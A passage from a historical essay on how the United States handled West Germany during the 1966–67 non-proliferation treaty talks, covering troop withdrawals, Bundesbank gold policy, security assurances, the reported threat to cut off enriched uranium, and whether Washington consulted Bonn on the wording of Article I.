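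The Bundesbank helped finance the American deficit, including the part that came from the troops, by keeping its dollars. This was easier for Bonn than buying arms because it required no new money in the defence budget. According to a later American review of offset, published by the Office of the Historian, West Germany "fully committed itself" in 1967 not to buy American gold.

Historians disagree about how much Blessing gave away in his letter. Hubert Zimmermann argues that the Bundesbank gave up an important part of its monetary autonomy. Heide-Irene Schmidt replies that the letter only described existing practice, which the bank meant to continue. In her view, West Germany had no interest in using gold to force the United States to change policy, because this would have destabilised the monetary system on which its own economy depended. The letter's closing lines support her on continuity,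 since Blessing wrote that the bank had always intended its restraint as a contribution to monetary cooperation and would continue this policy. Zimmermann also has a point, because a central bank can abandon a habit more easily than a written assurance to the head of the Federal Reserve.

Blessing came to regret the letter. In a 1971 interview with *Der Spiegel*, a West German news magazine, he said that he felt "personally culpable" and that the bank should have converted its dollars into gold. He said he had given way partly because he feared the Americans would withdraw their troops. He also recalled telling McCloy by phone that the United States had a balance-of-payments problem, "nothing more", and that the Germans were being reasonable about gold.

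This is the clearest evidence that fear of a troop withdrawal changed a West German decision during the talks, though the decision was a concession on gold, not on the treaty. The evidence comes from Blessing, who made the decision, but he was speaking four years later and had reason to stress the pressure he had been under. His account does not show that McCloy threatened him. He said that he took the danger more seriously than the government in Bonn did, apart from Schröder, who kept asking him to help the Americans. He may have needed no threat, since he could picture the consequences himself.

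The bond purchases were less of a burden on Bonn than the dispute of 1966 might suggest. The later American review found that they caused the Germans "some pain, though not much", because West Germany was running huge payments surpluses. The purchases improved the American statistics, but the United States would eventually have to repay the money, and many critics complained that the bonds only postponed the problem.

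The American withdrawal equaled nearly a sixth of the 225,000 soldiers in the US Army in Europe. It included two brigades that would rotate between the United States and Germany. The speaker at Fregene thought the cuts were "neither disastrous nor basically wrong". He was more troubled by how the three governments had bargained over costs, which he took as a sign that allies were now putting national interests ahead of compromise. The Office of the Historian concludes that the agreement avoided dramatic reductions in American and British forces, at some expense to American economic interests. McCloy had, in effect, accepted less money to limit the withdrawals.

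### Where the troops met the treaty

While McCloy was working on the settlement, the argument over the NPT was reaching its height in Bonn. Foreign Minister Brandt visited Washington on 8 and 9 February 1967, and American hopes of winning West German approval for the treaty dominated the agenda. To reassure him, Rusk said that Johnson spent much more time on Europe than on the "relatively straight-forward problem" in Vietnam, according to Guderzo's *Johnson and the Atlantic Alliance in 1967*. The remark suggests that Rusk was not trying to make Brandt fear a troop withdrawal.

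Brandt also discussed the treaty with McNamara, whom West Germans associated with troop cuts more than anyone else. The US disarmament agency's chronology, published by the National Security Archive, lists European unity, safeguards, industrial espionage and nuclear blackmail as the subjects of Brandt's treaty talks with Rusk and McNamara, but does not mention troops. The agency drew up the chronology only to document its consultations on the treaty, so it could easily have left out a remark about troops.

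West German critics of the treaty are a better source, because they would have gained from exposing American pressure. On 1 March, Thomas Hughes, the State Department's director of intelligence and research, surveyed their arguments in *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Hughes 1967). They feared lost technology, communist inspectors spying on industry, permanent inferiority to Britain and France, and a deal between Washington and Moscow behind Germany's back. The survey does not mention a threat to remove American troops if Bonn refused to sign. In mid-February Strauss had written to Kiesinger and called the treaty a "super-Yalta", after the 1945 conference at which the wartime allies had settled much of Europe's future. Since he was willing to use such language to his own chancellor, he would probably have protested about a threat too, had he known of one.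 Kiesinger could have received a private warning and not told him, but no one in these records mentions one.

American officials had good reasons to avoid a threat. The embassy in Bonn wanted West Germans to believe that Washington had taken their interests fully into account and that they had consented freely. Hughes reported that some observers warned a signature under duress would be worth less and could weaken the government. If Strauss and other CSU ministers resigned, Kiesinger might still win a vote on the treaty, but with the support of only a minority of his own party. Hughes doubted that Kiesinger could then hold the coalition together.

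Hughes also expected Bonn to sign eventually, because refusing would damage its moral standing and its policy of improving relations with Eastern Europe. An official who held this view had little to gain from threatening to withdraw troops. His forecast was right, although he could not have known how long Bonn would take.

Washington also tried to calm Kiesinger. On 10 March he received William Foster, the head of the US disarmament agency. The Wilson Center's *US Embassy Bonn Telegram 10500 to State Department* (1967) describes the meeting as an effort to strengthen West German confidence. Kiesinger told Foster he was worried about "erosion" and "uncertainty" in relations with the United States. Because his unease was about the whole relationship, neither Foster, who was responsible for the treaty, nor McCloy, who was responsible for the troops, could remove it alone.

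In April NATO's new Nuclear Planning Group held its first meeting, where ministers discussed what part countries with nuclear weapons on their soil should have in planning for the weapons' storage and use. The trilateral talks ended soon afterwards. West Germany was thus gaining a larger voice in how the alliance might use its nuclear weapons while some of the allied troops on its territory were preparing to leave.

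On 10 May, Baron Karl Theodor von und zu Guttenberg, a CSU politician and state secretary in Kiesinger's office, finally raised the two questions together in a conversation with Rusk. He first told Rusk that the coalition might break up unless the treaty had a time limit. He then turned to the two brigades. In the record of the conversation, the National Security Archive's *German Views on NPT and NATO* (1967), he called the rotation a withdrawal "dressed up to look like a rotation". He said many Germans took it as a sign that the United States cared less about European security, particularly because it came up together with the treaty.

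Guttenberg, whom Hughes had listed among the treaty's critics, had reason to stress these fears because public anxiety strengthened his case for a time limit. He also said that the rotation did not alarm him personally. Still, his account explains how the two issues affected each other in Bonn without anyone in Washington linking them. The troop cut made the treaty look like part of an American retreat, which in turn made it harder to explain the cut as routine.

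Rusk answered the questions about the troops and the treaty separately. He did not hint that a cooperative Germany would find it easier to keep American brigades, though this was a natural opportunity to use the troops to win a signature. On the treaty, he argued that a time limit would encourage countries to prepare to build weapons as soon as it expired, and that many people would read German obstinacy as a sign of nuclear ambition. He was certainly applying pressure, but by warning of damage to Germany's reputation rather than a loss of protection.

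Rusk said that the troop rotation was "an effect and not a cause", meaning that it resulted from growing impatience in Congress and among the American public. In his view, the Europeans held the United States to its full commitments because the Soviet threat remained, but relaxed their own defence efforts because relations with Moscow were improving. He pointed out that the United States was losing 200 men a week and had suffered 200,000 casualties since 1945 in the fight against communism, and he did not see how anyone could question its determination after that.

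Guttenberg had also heard from London that Washington was proposing a binding agreement on NATO force levels, with a guarantee against further withdrawals. Rusk said the United States had made no such formal proposal but was willing to consider one if it bound the other members too. So he was ready to make American troop levels depend on what the Europeans contributed, but he set no condition about the NPT.

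This conversation is stronger evidence than the timing of the cuts, because the two subjects came up together and the record was secret. But it covers only one meeting, and another official could have spoken differently elsewhere. Brandt's behaviour is also inconclusive. He stressed his support for a non-proliferation treaty at a NATO meeting in June, a few weeks after the withdrawals became known, but he had already favoured one in principle in February.

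### Why a withdrawal threat was hard to use

American troops in Germany served American interests as well as German ones, because they held NATO together and gave Washington a strong voice in European affairs. Bator warned Johnson that cuts made openly for financial reasons, on top of British ones, would seem to prove de Gaulle's claim that the British and Americans cared more about money than about Europe's safety. Over a few years, Bator thought, the United States might face a hostile France, a bankrupt Britain and an "alienated and deeply neurotic" Germany.

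A unilateral cut would also weaken Washington's bargaining position with Moscow. The Soviet Union kept large forces in Eastern Europe, and Bator hoped that the two sides might one day agree to withdraw troops together. If the United States had already sent soldiers home to save money, it could not offer their withdrawal in exchange for Soviet cuts.

Bonn could easily believe a threat to withdraw some American troops, because the Pentagon wanted the savings and the Senate wanted the men home. A complete withdrawal would have frightened Bonn far more, but it would have done the most damage to American interests, and McNamara thought it inconceivable. The credible threat was therefore a modest cut, and it was doubtful that losing a few brigades would make a government give up something it considered vital.

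The modest cut was weak leverage because it was so believable. A threat works only if the target expects that giving way will prevent the loss. In 1967 West Germany accepted limits on its use of dollars and bought American bonds, but 35,000 soldiers still left. The concessions probably kept the number down, but a West German minister could reasonably conclude that Congress and the Pentagon would keep seeking cuts whatever Bonn did. He might still make concessions to slow the cuts, or decide that there was little point.

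Once a brigade has gone home, Washington can also no longer threaten to withdraw it, and the ally may start to plan without it. Rotation reduced this problem because the units remained assigned to Germany and could return. For the same reason, rotation was a milder punishment than permanent withdrawal, if anyone meant it as a punishment at all.

Washington did have one advantage in that Bonn had no alternative protector. De Gaulle's independence from Washington appealed to many West German conservatives, but after Kiesinger visited him in January 1967, Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, commented that "Bonn's heart still belongs to Daddy". France could not replace the American guarantee, so West German leaders had to take even an unlikely withdrawal seriously. Blessing's letter suggests how far a worried official might go to prevent one.

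The threat to withdraw troops was particularly ill-suited to getting Bonn to sign the NPT. West Germany could do without its own nuclear weapons because the United States protected it, and the troops were the visible part of that protection. Withdrawing them to punish Bonn for refusing to sign would have given West Germany a much stronger reason to want nuclear weapons.

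## Security assurances and nuclear fuel supply

American troops were a poor means of winning a West German signature, but Washington could also offer security assurances. A security assurance is a protector's promise to defend an ally, or to keep doing so under stated conditions, and the protector can refuse or withdraw it. President Kennedy had linked West German restraint to American protection in his talk with the British in 1962. Ten months earlier, according to the National Security Archive, he had asked Chancellor Adenauer whether Adenauer still stood by his 1954 promise.

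According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's internal history of the Johnson years, Foreign Minister Schröder said in 1964 that West Germany could join a pact not to acquire nuclear weapons only after the MLF existed. By early 1967 nobody expected the MLF to be created, and Bonn was asking for less. It wanted a way out of the treaty if NATO dissolved, protection against nuclear blackmail, confirmation that NATO's existing nuclear arrangements could continue, and a secure supply of fuel for its reactors.

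### A treaty without an end and an alliance with an exit

From 1969 any member could leave NATO, while the draft NPT had no end date. West Germany might therefore renounce nuclear weapons permanently because it had American protection, then lose that protection a few years later and still be bound by the treaty.

The draft treaty attached to Malin's briefing of April 1967 allowed a country to withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events related to the subject matter of this Treaty" had jeopardised its supreme interests. The country had to give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain what the events were. The end of NATO would certainly have been an extraordinary event for Bonn, but it was less clear that it would have been related to the subject matter of a treaty on nuclear weapons.

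Secretary of State Rusk addressed this doubt when he met Foreign Minister Brandt in Bonn on 26 April 1967. According to the U.S. State Department's full memorandum of their conversation, *Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967), Rusk accepted that future changes in NATO would affect a treaty of indefinite duration. He saw no reason why a change that weakened NATO's ability to protect its remaining members could not count as an extraordinary event.

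This reading tied the two treaties together, because Bonn could cite the loss of American protection as grounds for leaving the NPT. The NPT let each party judge its own supreme interests, so Bonn would not have needed American permission, but Rusk's words would have made it harder for Washington to object. However, he spoke in a secret conversation, and a later secretary of state could have disowned the remark. Withdrawal was also less useful than it looked, because Bonn could leave on three months' notice but would have needed much longer to replace the American guarantee if NATO collapsed.

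West German leaders also asked for a time limit on the treaty, though they differed over its length and purpose. Chancellor Kiesinger reportedly had perhaps 15 years in mind, to make the treaty acceptable to his own party. Brandt suggested about five and presented the limit as a way to press the nuclear powers, since all parties would have to use the time to work towards disarmament. Ambassador Knappstein wanted a date after which countries could simply leave, as they could leave NATO. He told Rusk that if a small nuclear charge could dig the foundations of a house in eight years' time, Germany would have given up the technology before anyone knew its value.

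Italy and Japan disliked the unlimited term too. In February 1967 Rusk told the Italian ambassador that Moscow would not accept a right to withdraw if five years passed without progress on disarmament. The United States instead offered a review conference after five years. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency conceded that this did not entirely satisfy the non-nuclear countries, because they could use a conference to criticise the nuclear powers but it would not release anyone from the treaty. The final text set an initial term of 25 years, after which the parties would meet under Article X to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for fixed periods.

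Bonn's request for a clause against nuclear blackmail made no progress in these months. NATO promised to defend West Germany against attack, but Moscow might still extract concessions by threatening a country that had renounced nuclear weapons. Washington did not definitively reject the idea, but it preferred to handle such assurances at the United Nations. It also feared that a clause would revive a proposal by the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to ban the use of nuclear weapons against non-nuclear countries that had none on their territory. That ban would not have protected West Germany, where the United States kept warheads.

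The United Nations had little to offer Bonn. According to Alberque, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain drafted a resolution on security assurances, which the Security Council adopted in June 1968. But West Germany was not a UN member, and the Soviet Union, whose threats Bonn feared, could veto any action by the Council.

### The four answers of April 1967

Washington was more forthcoming about what the treaty would not affect. In January 1967 Knappstein went through the draft articles with William Foster, the head of the disarmament agency. *Draft Articles of Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967), the American record of a meeting on 13 January, lists the State Department's legal adviser and the agency's general counsel among those present. According to Alberque, Knappstein and his counsellor, Berndt von Staden, put twelve detailed questions to Foster that month.

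American officials realised that a standard set of answers would help them win over other allies. They reduced the twelve questions to four and sent the answers to NATO on 4 April. On 28 April Foster gave the answers to Alexei Roshchin, the Soviet negotiator in Geneva, and the allies received the final version on 3 May.

| Subject | What the treaty did not prohibit, according to Washington | Limit |
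| --- | --- | --- |
| Delivery systems | Transferring missiles, aircraft or other delivery systems to an ally | No bombs, warheads or other nuclear explosives, even for peaceful use |
| Consultation | Nuclear consultation and planning within NATO | No transfer of weapons or of control over them may result |
| Deployment | Keeping American-owned and American-controlled weapons on allied territory | No transfer before a decision to go to war, after which the treaty no longer governs |
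| European unity | A new federal European state inheriting the nuclear status of a former member | The new state must control its own defence and its foreign policy on security |

The wording followed a proposal by the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, in the autumn of 1966 that the treaty should state what it prohibited, not what it allowed. The treaty therefore gave NATO no stated right to keep warheads in Germany. The practice was safe only if the ban did not cover it, so Bonn needed to know how broadly Moscow read the ban.

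The most awkward feature of the dual-key arrangement was the release of American warheads to West German units in a war, which looks very like the transfer that Article I forbids. In its April 1967 answer on deployment, Washington said that the treaty would no longer govern once there was a decision to go to war. Rusk and Gromyko had already agreed in 1966 that it would not cover a general war, when "all bets are off". The 1967 answer was looser, because it was not limited to general war and left unclear whose decision counted. Foster told the West Germans that in peacetime their forces could own delivery vehicles and train on them as long as the vehicles carried no real warheads.

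The answer on Europe left open only a remote possibility, because a European federation would have to get its warheads from Britain or France. Lord Chalfont, the British disarmament minister, had said publicly in 1965 that Britain did not intend to merge its nuclear forces with its allies', and de Gaulle was hardly more likely to give up control of France's.

### How far Moscow accepted the answers

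The four answers were American statements about the treaty, not part of its text, and they did not bind the other parties. Washington gave them more weight by promising Bonn that it would publish them when it submitted the treaty to the Senate. It also wanted the Soviet government to see them beforehand and raise no objection. Rusk explained to his colleagues that if the two superpowers publicly contradicted each other on a crucial point, they could hardly pretend to have a treaty, and opponents in Germany and Italy would have a pretext for rejecting it. If Moscow let the American reading stand, he reasoned, the United States would be in a strong position.

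Alberque writes that the Soviet delegation received the text without comment and never raised it in the Geneva conference. According to the disarmament agency's history, however, Foster warned Roshchin that Soviet opposition would create "very serious problems", and Roshchin observed that the USSR would not be bound by unilateral interpretations. The history adds that the West Germans were satisfied with the answers themselves but remained concerned about the Soviet view.

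Moscow had conceded more on consultation and deployment than on European unity. Gromyko had told Rusk in October 1966 that the treaty should not ban consultation, though he reserved the right to return to the matter. Soviet negotiators had also dropped language against placing nuclear weapons on allied territory and training allied soldiers to use them. But Rusk told Brandt on 26 April that Foster and Roshchin had found substantial differences over European unity the day before. Brandt mentioned a solution that he attributed to Ambassador McGhee, in which a United States of Europe could use the treaty's withdrawal clause. However, a federation that had to leave the NPT to keep nuclear weapons would have gained nothing from the American answer.

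The timing of the ratifications helped Bonn. Soviet officials had told Washington that they would not ratify until the Senate had held its hearings, so that they could check how the administration explained the treaty to Congress. The four answers entered the congressional record on 9 July 1968, and both superpowers deposited their ratifications on 5 March 1970. Moscow therefore joined the treaty knowing how the United States interpreted it. Having kept quiet, it could hardly claim later that it had been deceived. It could still say that it had never agreed to the interpretation, and Roshchin had already given it grounds to do so.

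The French paper that Strauss had passed to Brandt traced this risk to the treaty's language on "indirect control" of nuclear weapons, which it said Washington and Moscow interpreted differently. The danger did not appear until April 2015, when Russia accused the United States and its allies of violating Articles I and II by training soldiers from non-nuclear countries to use nuclear weapons and including those countries in nuclear planning. Alberque calls this a break with a policy that Moscow had followed since the mid-1960s. The American answers had gone largely unchallenged for almost half a century, far longer than Bonn's critics of the treaty expected, but Moscow had always been able to object.

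### New benefits and old commitments

Most of the April answers confirmed that Bonn would keep the delivery systems and American warheads it already had if it signed. This mattered a great deal, because no West German government could have accepted a treaty that dismantled its own defence. But these assurances only reduced what Bonn would lose by signing. They were not inducements, since Bonn would presumably have kept the same arrangements if it had refused.

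The Nuclear Planning Group, which NATO created in December 1966, offered more. It did the alliance's detailed work on nuclear planning, and West Germany had a permanent seat alongside the United States and Britain. Nuclear consultation had previously taken place mostly between Washington and individual host countries, or in the full alliance. The group was also clearly connected to the treaty. In September 1966 Chancellor Erhard had told President Johnson that nobody expected a "hardware solution" any longer, provided the German people knew what voice they would have in nuclear strategy. Washington responded with the seat, which made the loss of the MLF easier to bear. It was a generous inducement but not a very binding one, because Bonn took the seat almost three years before signing the NPT and Washington did not make it conditional on a signature.

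Rusk's reading of the withdrawal clause was also new, and it may have been worth more to Bonn than the written answers because it dealt with the possible loss of NATO. But Washington gave up little by offering it, and it took the weakest form of any of the assurances. Washington did not specify in any of them how many American troops would stay in Germany, or for how long.

Some smaller concessions addressed West German worries about industry. Bonn feared missing out on civilian "spin-off" from military nuclear research. American officials replied that they had gained little from it, and the April draft stated that any technological by-products should be available to all parties. The draft also supported using instruments at selected points in a plant, which would reduce the need for inspectors to move around it. To calm fears of spying, Washington pointed out that a country could already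 veto individual IAEA inspectors. Fisher's *Memorandum From the Acting Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* discussed putting this in writing and promising American support if anyone challenged the rejection of a Soviet inspector. That promise would have gone beyond the existing rules. A senior State Department official disagreed with much of the memorandum.

### The reported threat to cut off enriched uranium

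Nuclear fuel was the only issue on which a West German minister alleged an outright American threat. The isotope that sustains a chain reaction makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium, and many power reactors need fuel in which an enrichment plant has raised that share. The United States was then Western Europe's main source of enriched uranium.

Strauss (1967) wrote in *Letter, Minister Franz J. Strauß to Chancellor Kurt G. Kiesinger* on 15 February that the United States was "allegedly" threatening to withdraw this fuel. He urged Kiesinger not to sign under "the pressure of the American blackmail", and warned that the treaty would make Germany the divided object of a "super-cartel" of world powers. He argued that any government that signed would have given up its most essential right of sovereignty "out of weakness or blindness".

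Strauss's letter is weak evidence that anyone made the threat, though as a former minister for nuclear affairs he understood what a loss of fuel would mean. He was reacting to press reports and to calls from members of the European Economic Community's Commission. He did not name an American who had made the threat or a German who had received it, and his word "allegedly" suggests he was not sure of it. He did not mention a threat to withdraw troops.

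The rumour may have come from the treaty itself. An early draft of Article III, which Washington had given its allies before March 1967, would have barred every party from supplying fissionable material to non-nuclear countries except under IAEA safeguards. Euratom inspected West Germany's plants, and Bonn and its partners were resisting IAEA inspection. If West Germany had stayed out of the treaty and kept refusing that inspection, the United States would have had to stop its deliveries. A worried listener in Brussels could have inferred this from the draft without any American official making a threat.

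In the disarmament agency's account of the fuel talks, the West Germans proposed a secret written understanding on supplies. Washington refused, but promised to provide fuel for peaceful purposes under adequate safeguards. The account contains no American threat. Italy did get a written assurance, an American memorandum stating that the treaty would not prevent the supply of fuel for an Italian warship. American officials may have been wary of a secret commitment because they would have to defend the treaty before the Senate. But a suspicious minister in Bonn could easily have seen the refusal as a way to keep open the option of threatening to cut off fuel.

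In 1965 the State Department had rejected a milder form of economic pressure. The disarmament agency wanted Congress to pass a non-proliferation resolution, and its draft implied economic retaliation against countries that acquired nuclear weapons. The State Department vetoed the plan, partly because it feared that even a vague threat could backfire. Swidbert Schnippenkötter, Bonn's disarmament commissioner, did not expect serious retaliation. Asked in September 1968 what would happen if West Germany did not sign the treaty, he predicted "a certain annoyance" among American Democrats and little else, according to the Wilson Center. He opposed the treaty and had reason to play down the risks, but he would have found it hard to leave out a known threat to the country's reactor fuel.

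West Germany's request for a secret guarantee suggests that it did depend on US nuclear fuel. But its nuclear power industry was still young in 1967, so a cut-off would have hurt plans for new reactors more than the existing electricity supply. Bonn could also look for fuel elsewhere. The US Atomic Energy Commission studied why West Germany might want its own source of enriched uranium, possibly by contributing to the French plant at Pierrelatte. The Wilson Center's summary of that study reports a fear that such a project could lead to a Franco-German military alliance and a "third force" dominating Western Europe. A US cut-off would have given Bonn a reason to acquire enrichment technology, which can also produce material for bombs and which the NPT was meant to keep under control.

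The United States sent a written warning about fuel in 1971, more than a year after West Germany had signed the treaty. Under the final treaty, Euratom's members were supposed to have a safeguards agreement with the IAEA by March 1972, and they were going to miss the deadline. In July the Atomic Energy Commission wrote to Euratom's supply agency that American obligations might require it to suspend or end fuel deliveries. The Community's officials were uneasy and pressed for a written assurance. Moscow was considering using the threat of a cut-off to speed up ratification.

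In their December 1971 memorandum, *U.S Policy for Implementing Article III of the NPT*, Pollack and Hillenbrand advised against stopping fuel supplies to Euratom. Hillenbrand, who had been at the embassy in Bonn when Erhard fell from power, was now in charge of European affairs at the State Department. The two officials proposed a "rule of reason" under which the United States would keep supplying Euratom as long as an agreement was clearly in sight. They argued that withholding fuel would strengthen the treaty's opponents, "in Germany in particular", and that Europeans would see it as an attempt to force them into an agreement on the IAEA's terms. Their superior approved the proposal on 7 December, assuming that the Atomic Energy Commission agreed and Congress would not object.

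## What Washington told Bonn about its talks with Moscow

American officials showed the treaty's central articles to Moscow before they showed them to Bonn. Chancellor Kiesinger complained publicly in February 1967, and on 1 March G. W. Moser of the US disarmament agency drafted a reply. The National Security Archive has published his memorandum along with the agency's dated list of contacts with West German officials since January 1965. Moser wrote that, once Bonn had the text, consultation had been "as complete as circumstances will allow". He also proposed defending Secretary of State Rusk's decision to approach Moscow first.

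Consultation means showing an ally a position early enough for its objections to change the result, while notification means informing the ally afterwards, however fully. A long list of meetings may therefore not show that Washington consulted Bonn. That depends more on what Bonn had received by a given date and whether Washington could still change it. West Germany also depended on Washington more than Britain, Canada and Italy did, because they had seats on the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, where governments negotiated the treaty, and West Germany did not.

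### The record before the autumn of 1966

Moser thought the American record had been good until the autumn of 1966, "perhaps because we stood foursquare with them" on keeping the MLF possible. In July 1965 Washington held high-level talks with Bonn before presenting its first draft treaty. It also discouraged Britain from presenting a draft that would have outlawed the MLF.

The following winter President Johnson wanted to amend the American draft, and he wrote to Chancellor Erhard on 12 February 1966 to explain the changes. Erhard replied on 25 February that the changes might rule out the "European option", under which a united Europe could one day have nuclear weapons. Johnson tried to reassure him on 2 March, and Erhard asked for further clarification. The United States presented the amendments in Geneva on 22 March. Erhard had more than five weeks to object, though the chronology does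 not show whether his letters changed any wording.

Bonn also had some warning that American policy might change. In July 1966 Foster, the disarmament agency's head, told two West German ministers that he personally saw no sense in holding out for a jointly owned force. Defence Minister von Hassel hinted that Bonn might give it up. But three days later Erhard wrote to Johnson that the treaty must leave that option open.

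### The wording of Article I

Rusk met Foreign Minister Gromyko in New York on 22 September 1966. In the Soviet record (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *The Issue of Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, 1966), Rusk asked for strict confidentiality because Washington had not yet discussed this approach with its allies. In the American account, Gromyko insisted on complete discretion and said he had not told his allies about the talks. Both men very likely wanted secrecy.

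Foster and his Soviet counterpart, Roshchin, then tried to write a treaty article that both governments could accept. On 24 September Foster suggested a ban on transferring nuclear weapons to non-nuclear states "directly, or indirectly through military alliances". Roshchin wanted to change "through" to "to", which would have barred NATO itself from owning warheads and plainly banned the MLF. Foster's wording would arguably still have allowed NATO to own them, provided that no non-nuclear member gained control of them.

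Gromyko later drew Rusk a diagram to explain the difference. He argued that NATO consisted of sixteen entities, its fifteen members and the alliance as a whole, and that the treaty should cover the sixteenth. Rusk replied that an alliance did not exist apart from its members.

Although no West German had yet read the article, Foster opposed Roshchin's change because it would further hurt West German feelings. To avoid that, Leonard Meeker, the State Department's legal adviser, suggested not naming the recipients at all. His suggestion led to the phrase "to any recipient whatsoever", which would cover an alliance without mentioning one.

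On 28 September Foster gave way and tentatively accepted an explicit ban on transfers to states "individually or collectively with other members of a military alliance". Washington overruled him. Foster's deputy, Adrian Fisher, argued that Moscow would accept nothing less, but the State Department thought that a "public funeral" for nuclear sharing would do too much political damage. Johnson did not want the treaty to rule out future arrangements that might be needed "to restrain certain allies and preserve the alliance". Bonn valued that option, but Johnson was protecting it partly as a way to control Bonn.

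*Working with the Adversary* (2023), by the American research organisation CNA, describes the US–Soviet understanding on NATO nuclear sharing as the often overlooked agreement that opened the way to the treaty. Alberque gives most of the credit to the week of talks in New York in September. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's internal history supports a later date for the wording, because Washington rejected the September draft and negotiators did not agree on another until December. The text was therefore unsettled for about ten weeks, during which American officials could have asked Bonn about it.

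By 14 October, Rusk and Fisher had settled on a new American version that would have let the allies jointly own missiles but not the warheads. Foster gave it to Roshchin on 10 November. A week later Roshchin handed him a complete Soviet draft treaty, and on 25 November the Soviet side offered two versions of Article I. In both, the nuclear powers promised not to transfer weapons "to any recipient whatsoever". One version also barred them from transferring control over the weapons, while the other said they would not "relinquish" control.

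Washington was about to accept the version with "relinquish" when Moscow chose the other one on 5 December. Foster told Rusk that "relinquish" might better protect West Germany's right to veto the use of nuclear weapons stationed on its territory. But he recommended accepting Moscow's choice and protecting the veto by explaining the American interpretation to the Soviets orally. West German leaders had long worried about who would decide whether to use these weapons, and they might well have asked Foster to hold out for "relinquish", but they had not seen either version.

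### Rusk's decision in October

Washington decided in mid-October to keep the new American text from Bonn. Notes of 17 October, published by the National Security Archive, record Rusk's guidance for a NATO Council meeting two days later, where Harlan Cleveland, the American ambassador to NATO, would report on the talks. Rusk allowed Cleveland to assure the allies firmly that the Council would discuss any treaty language before Washington "agreed" it with Moscow. This assurance left American negotiators free to discuss language with Moscow that the allies had never seen.

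The promise depended on what "agreed" meant. Washington could negotiate every word with Moscow and still keep the promise, as long as it consulted its allies before formally committing itself. By then, an ally who wanted a change would be asking Washington to reopen terms it had already worked out with Moscow.

Rusk had already given the new language informally to one person, apparently George Brown, the British foreign secretary. He did not intend to give it to anyone else for the time being, specifically not to the Germans. He saw no point in starting an argument over language that Moscow would probably reject. Johnson reportedly put the odds of Soviet acceptance at less than one in a hundred.

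Moser dates the formal decision to 18 October. In his account, Rusk also reasoned that no agreement with Moscow would bind the United States until it had consulted its allies. To give the Germans some warning, Rusk authorised Cleveland to tell the Council that American policy rested on two principles: not transferring nuclear weapons to non-nuclear countries and not giving up American control over them.

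This gave Bonn little warning. Since 1961 the United States had maintained that a ban on transferring control was compatible with the MLF, so a West German diplomat could hear both principles without realising that Washington had given up joint ownership of warheads. Rusk had privately concluded that joint ownership was "out".

The talks were public knowledge. On 21 October 1966, *Hopeful Signs At N.A.T.O. Talks*, a report in the newspaper The Press, quoted sources as saying that the superpowers were having "serious conversations about the language" of a treaty and that both were keeping their allies informed. But American officials did not show Bonn the wording under discussion.

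### What Bonn heard

The disarmament agency's chronology and its history together give a fairly close comparison of the two sets of talks.

| Date | Between Washington and Moscow | What American officials told Bonn | Could Article I still change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24–28 September 1966 | Foster and Roshchin produce a first draft | Rusk tells Erhard that his talk with Gromyko on the 24th made no progress | Yes, Washington soon rejects the draft |
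| 19–20 October | The new American text is ready, but Moscow has not seen it | Foster briefs a West German diplomat at the UN on the talks; the State Department tells the ambassador there is nothing new | Yes |
| 10–18 November | The two sides exchange drafts | An official reports further talks but "no new developments" | Yes |
| 25 November–7 December | Moscow offers two versions and chooses one | The State Department discusses allied consultation and changes in the draft with the ambassador | Yes, at least between the two versions |
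| 12–20 December | The negotiators finish their round of talks | Rusk, and later Ambassador McGhee, give Foreign Minister Brandt the text of Article I | In principle, because neither government is committed |
| January–April 1967 | The text of Articles I and II stays the same | American officials answer detailed questions about its meaning | Hardly, though other articles remain open |

Rusk's remark to Erhard in September was misleading, because according to the Soviet record he had told Gromyko on 24 September that there had been some progress towards closing the gap. He could have said in his defence that he and Gromyko had not agreed on any text. Soviet officials suspected that he was guarded with them partly because Erhard was about to arrive.

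On 20 October Nicholas Katzenbach, the under secretary of state, told Ambassador Knappstein that nothing had changed since Gromyko's meeting with Johnson ten days earlier. Knappstein asked, apparently in the same conversation, whether the old American draft was still valid. Katzenbach replied that Washington still supported it but was free to look for better language. This was accurate, but it left out that Rusk and Fisher had already settled on the better language.

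The answer of 18 November is harder to defend. An official of the disarmament agency told Alexy, a second secretary at the West German embassy, that there were no new developments, although Roshchin had given Foster a complete draft treaty the day before. The official may not have known about the draft, because access to the telegrams from New York was specially restricted. Even so, Washington left Bonn with a false impression while the text was changing from week to week.

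The chronology lists no contact with the West Germans between 28 October and 18 November, when Foster and Roshchin exchanged their drafts. This gap is suggestive but not conclusive, because the chronology is incomplete. For example, it omits Knappstein's long meeting with Foster on 13 January 1967. Alberque writes that the NATO Council had an Article I text as early as 15 October, but the notes of Rusk's guidance two days later make this very unlikely.

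On 2 December Foster told the other Western delegations on the Geneva committee that the talks had made progress. Rusk gave Article I to five allied foreign ministers, including Brandt, at the NATO meeting of 12–14 December, about a month after Moscow had received an American text. Brandt told Rusk to forget about a clause protecting the European option. He himself did not object to the article but was not sure he could persuade the cabinet to accept it.

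The contacts then became far more frequent, and the chronology lists more than twenty between 12 January and 22 February 1967, in Bonn, Washington and Paris. West German officials were sometimes grateful. Brandt told journalists on 28 January that Washington had kept his government adequately informed, and on 3 February Knappstein gave Rusk a note of thanks for detailed information about the US–Soviet talks.

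These remarks are good evidence of how much Bonn heard in January, but not that it had any influence over Article I. In his meeting with Foster, according to the National Security Archive, Knappstein repeated his December complaint that the text, at least at first reading, appeared to forbid "all options of any kind". Foster answered that existing American law followed the same principles. Knappstein then asked what NATO's new planning group could still do, which was a question about how to interpret the article. Washington eventually addressed his concerns by giving Bonn written interpretations, but Bonn got no change in the wording. The draft that Malin attached to his paper in April 1967 repeats almost word for word the December text of Articles I and II given in the agency's history.

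### What the allies changed in 1967

Bonn had more influence over the rest of the treaty. Malin wrote in April that most of the changes since December came "in direct response to German requests". He was preparing American officials for a trip to Germany and had reason to make Washington look accommodating, but the drafts partly support his claim.

The main argument was over inspections. Early in 1967 Washington proposed that non-nuclear countries, including those that Euratom already inspected, accept IAEA inspection of all their peaceful nuclear activities "as soon as practicable". Euratom's members feared that these inspections would enable industrial spying, break up their organisation and favour France, which would be exempt as a nuclear power.

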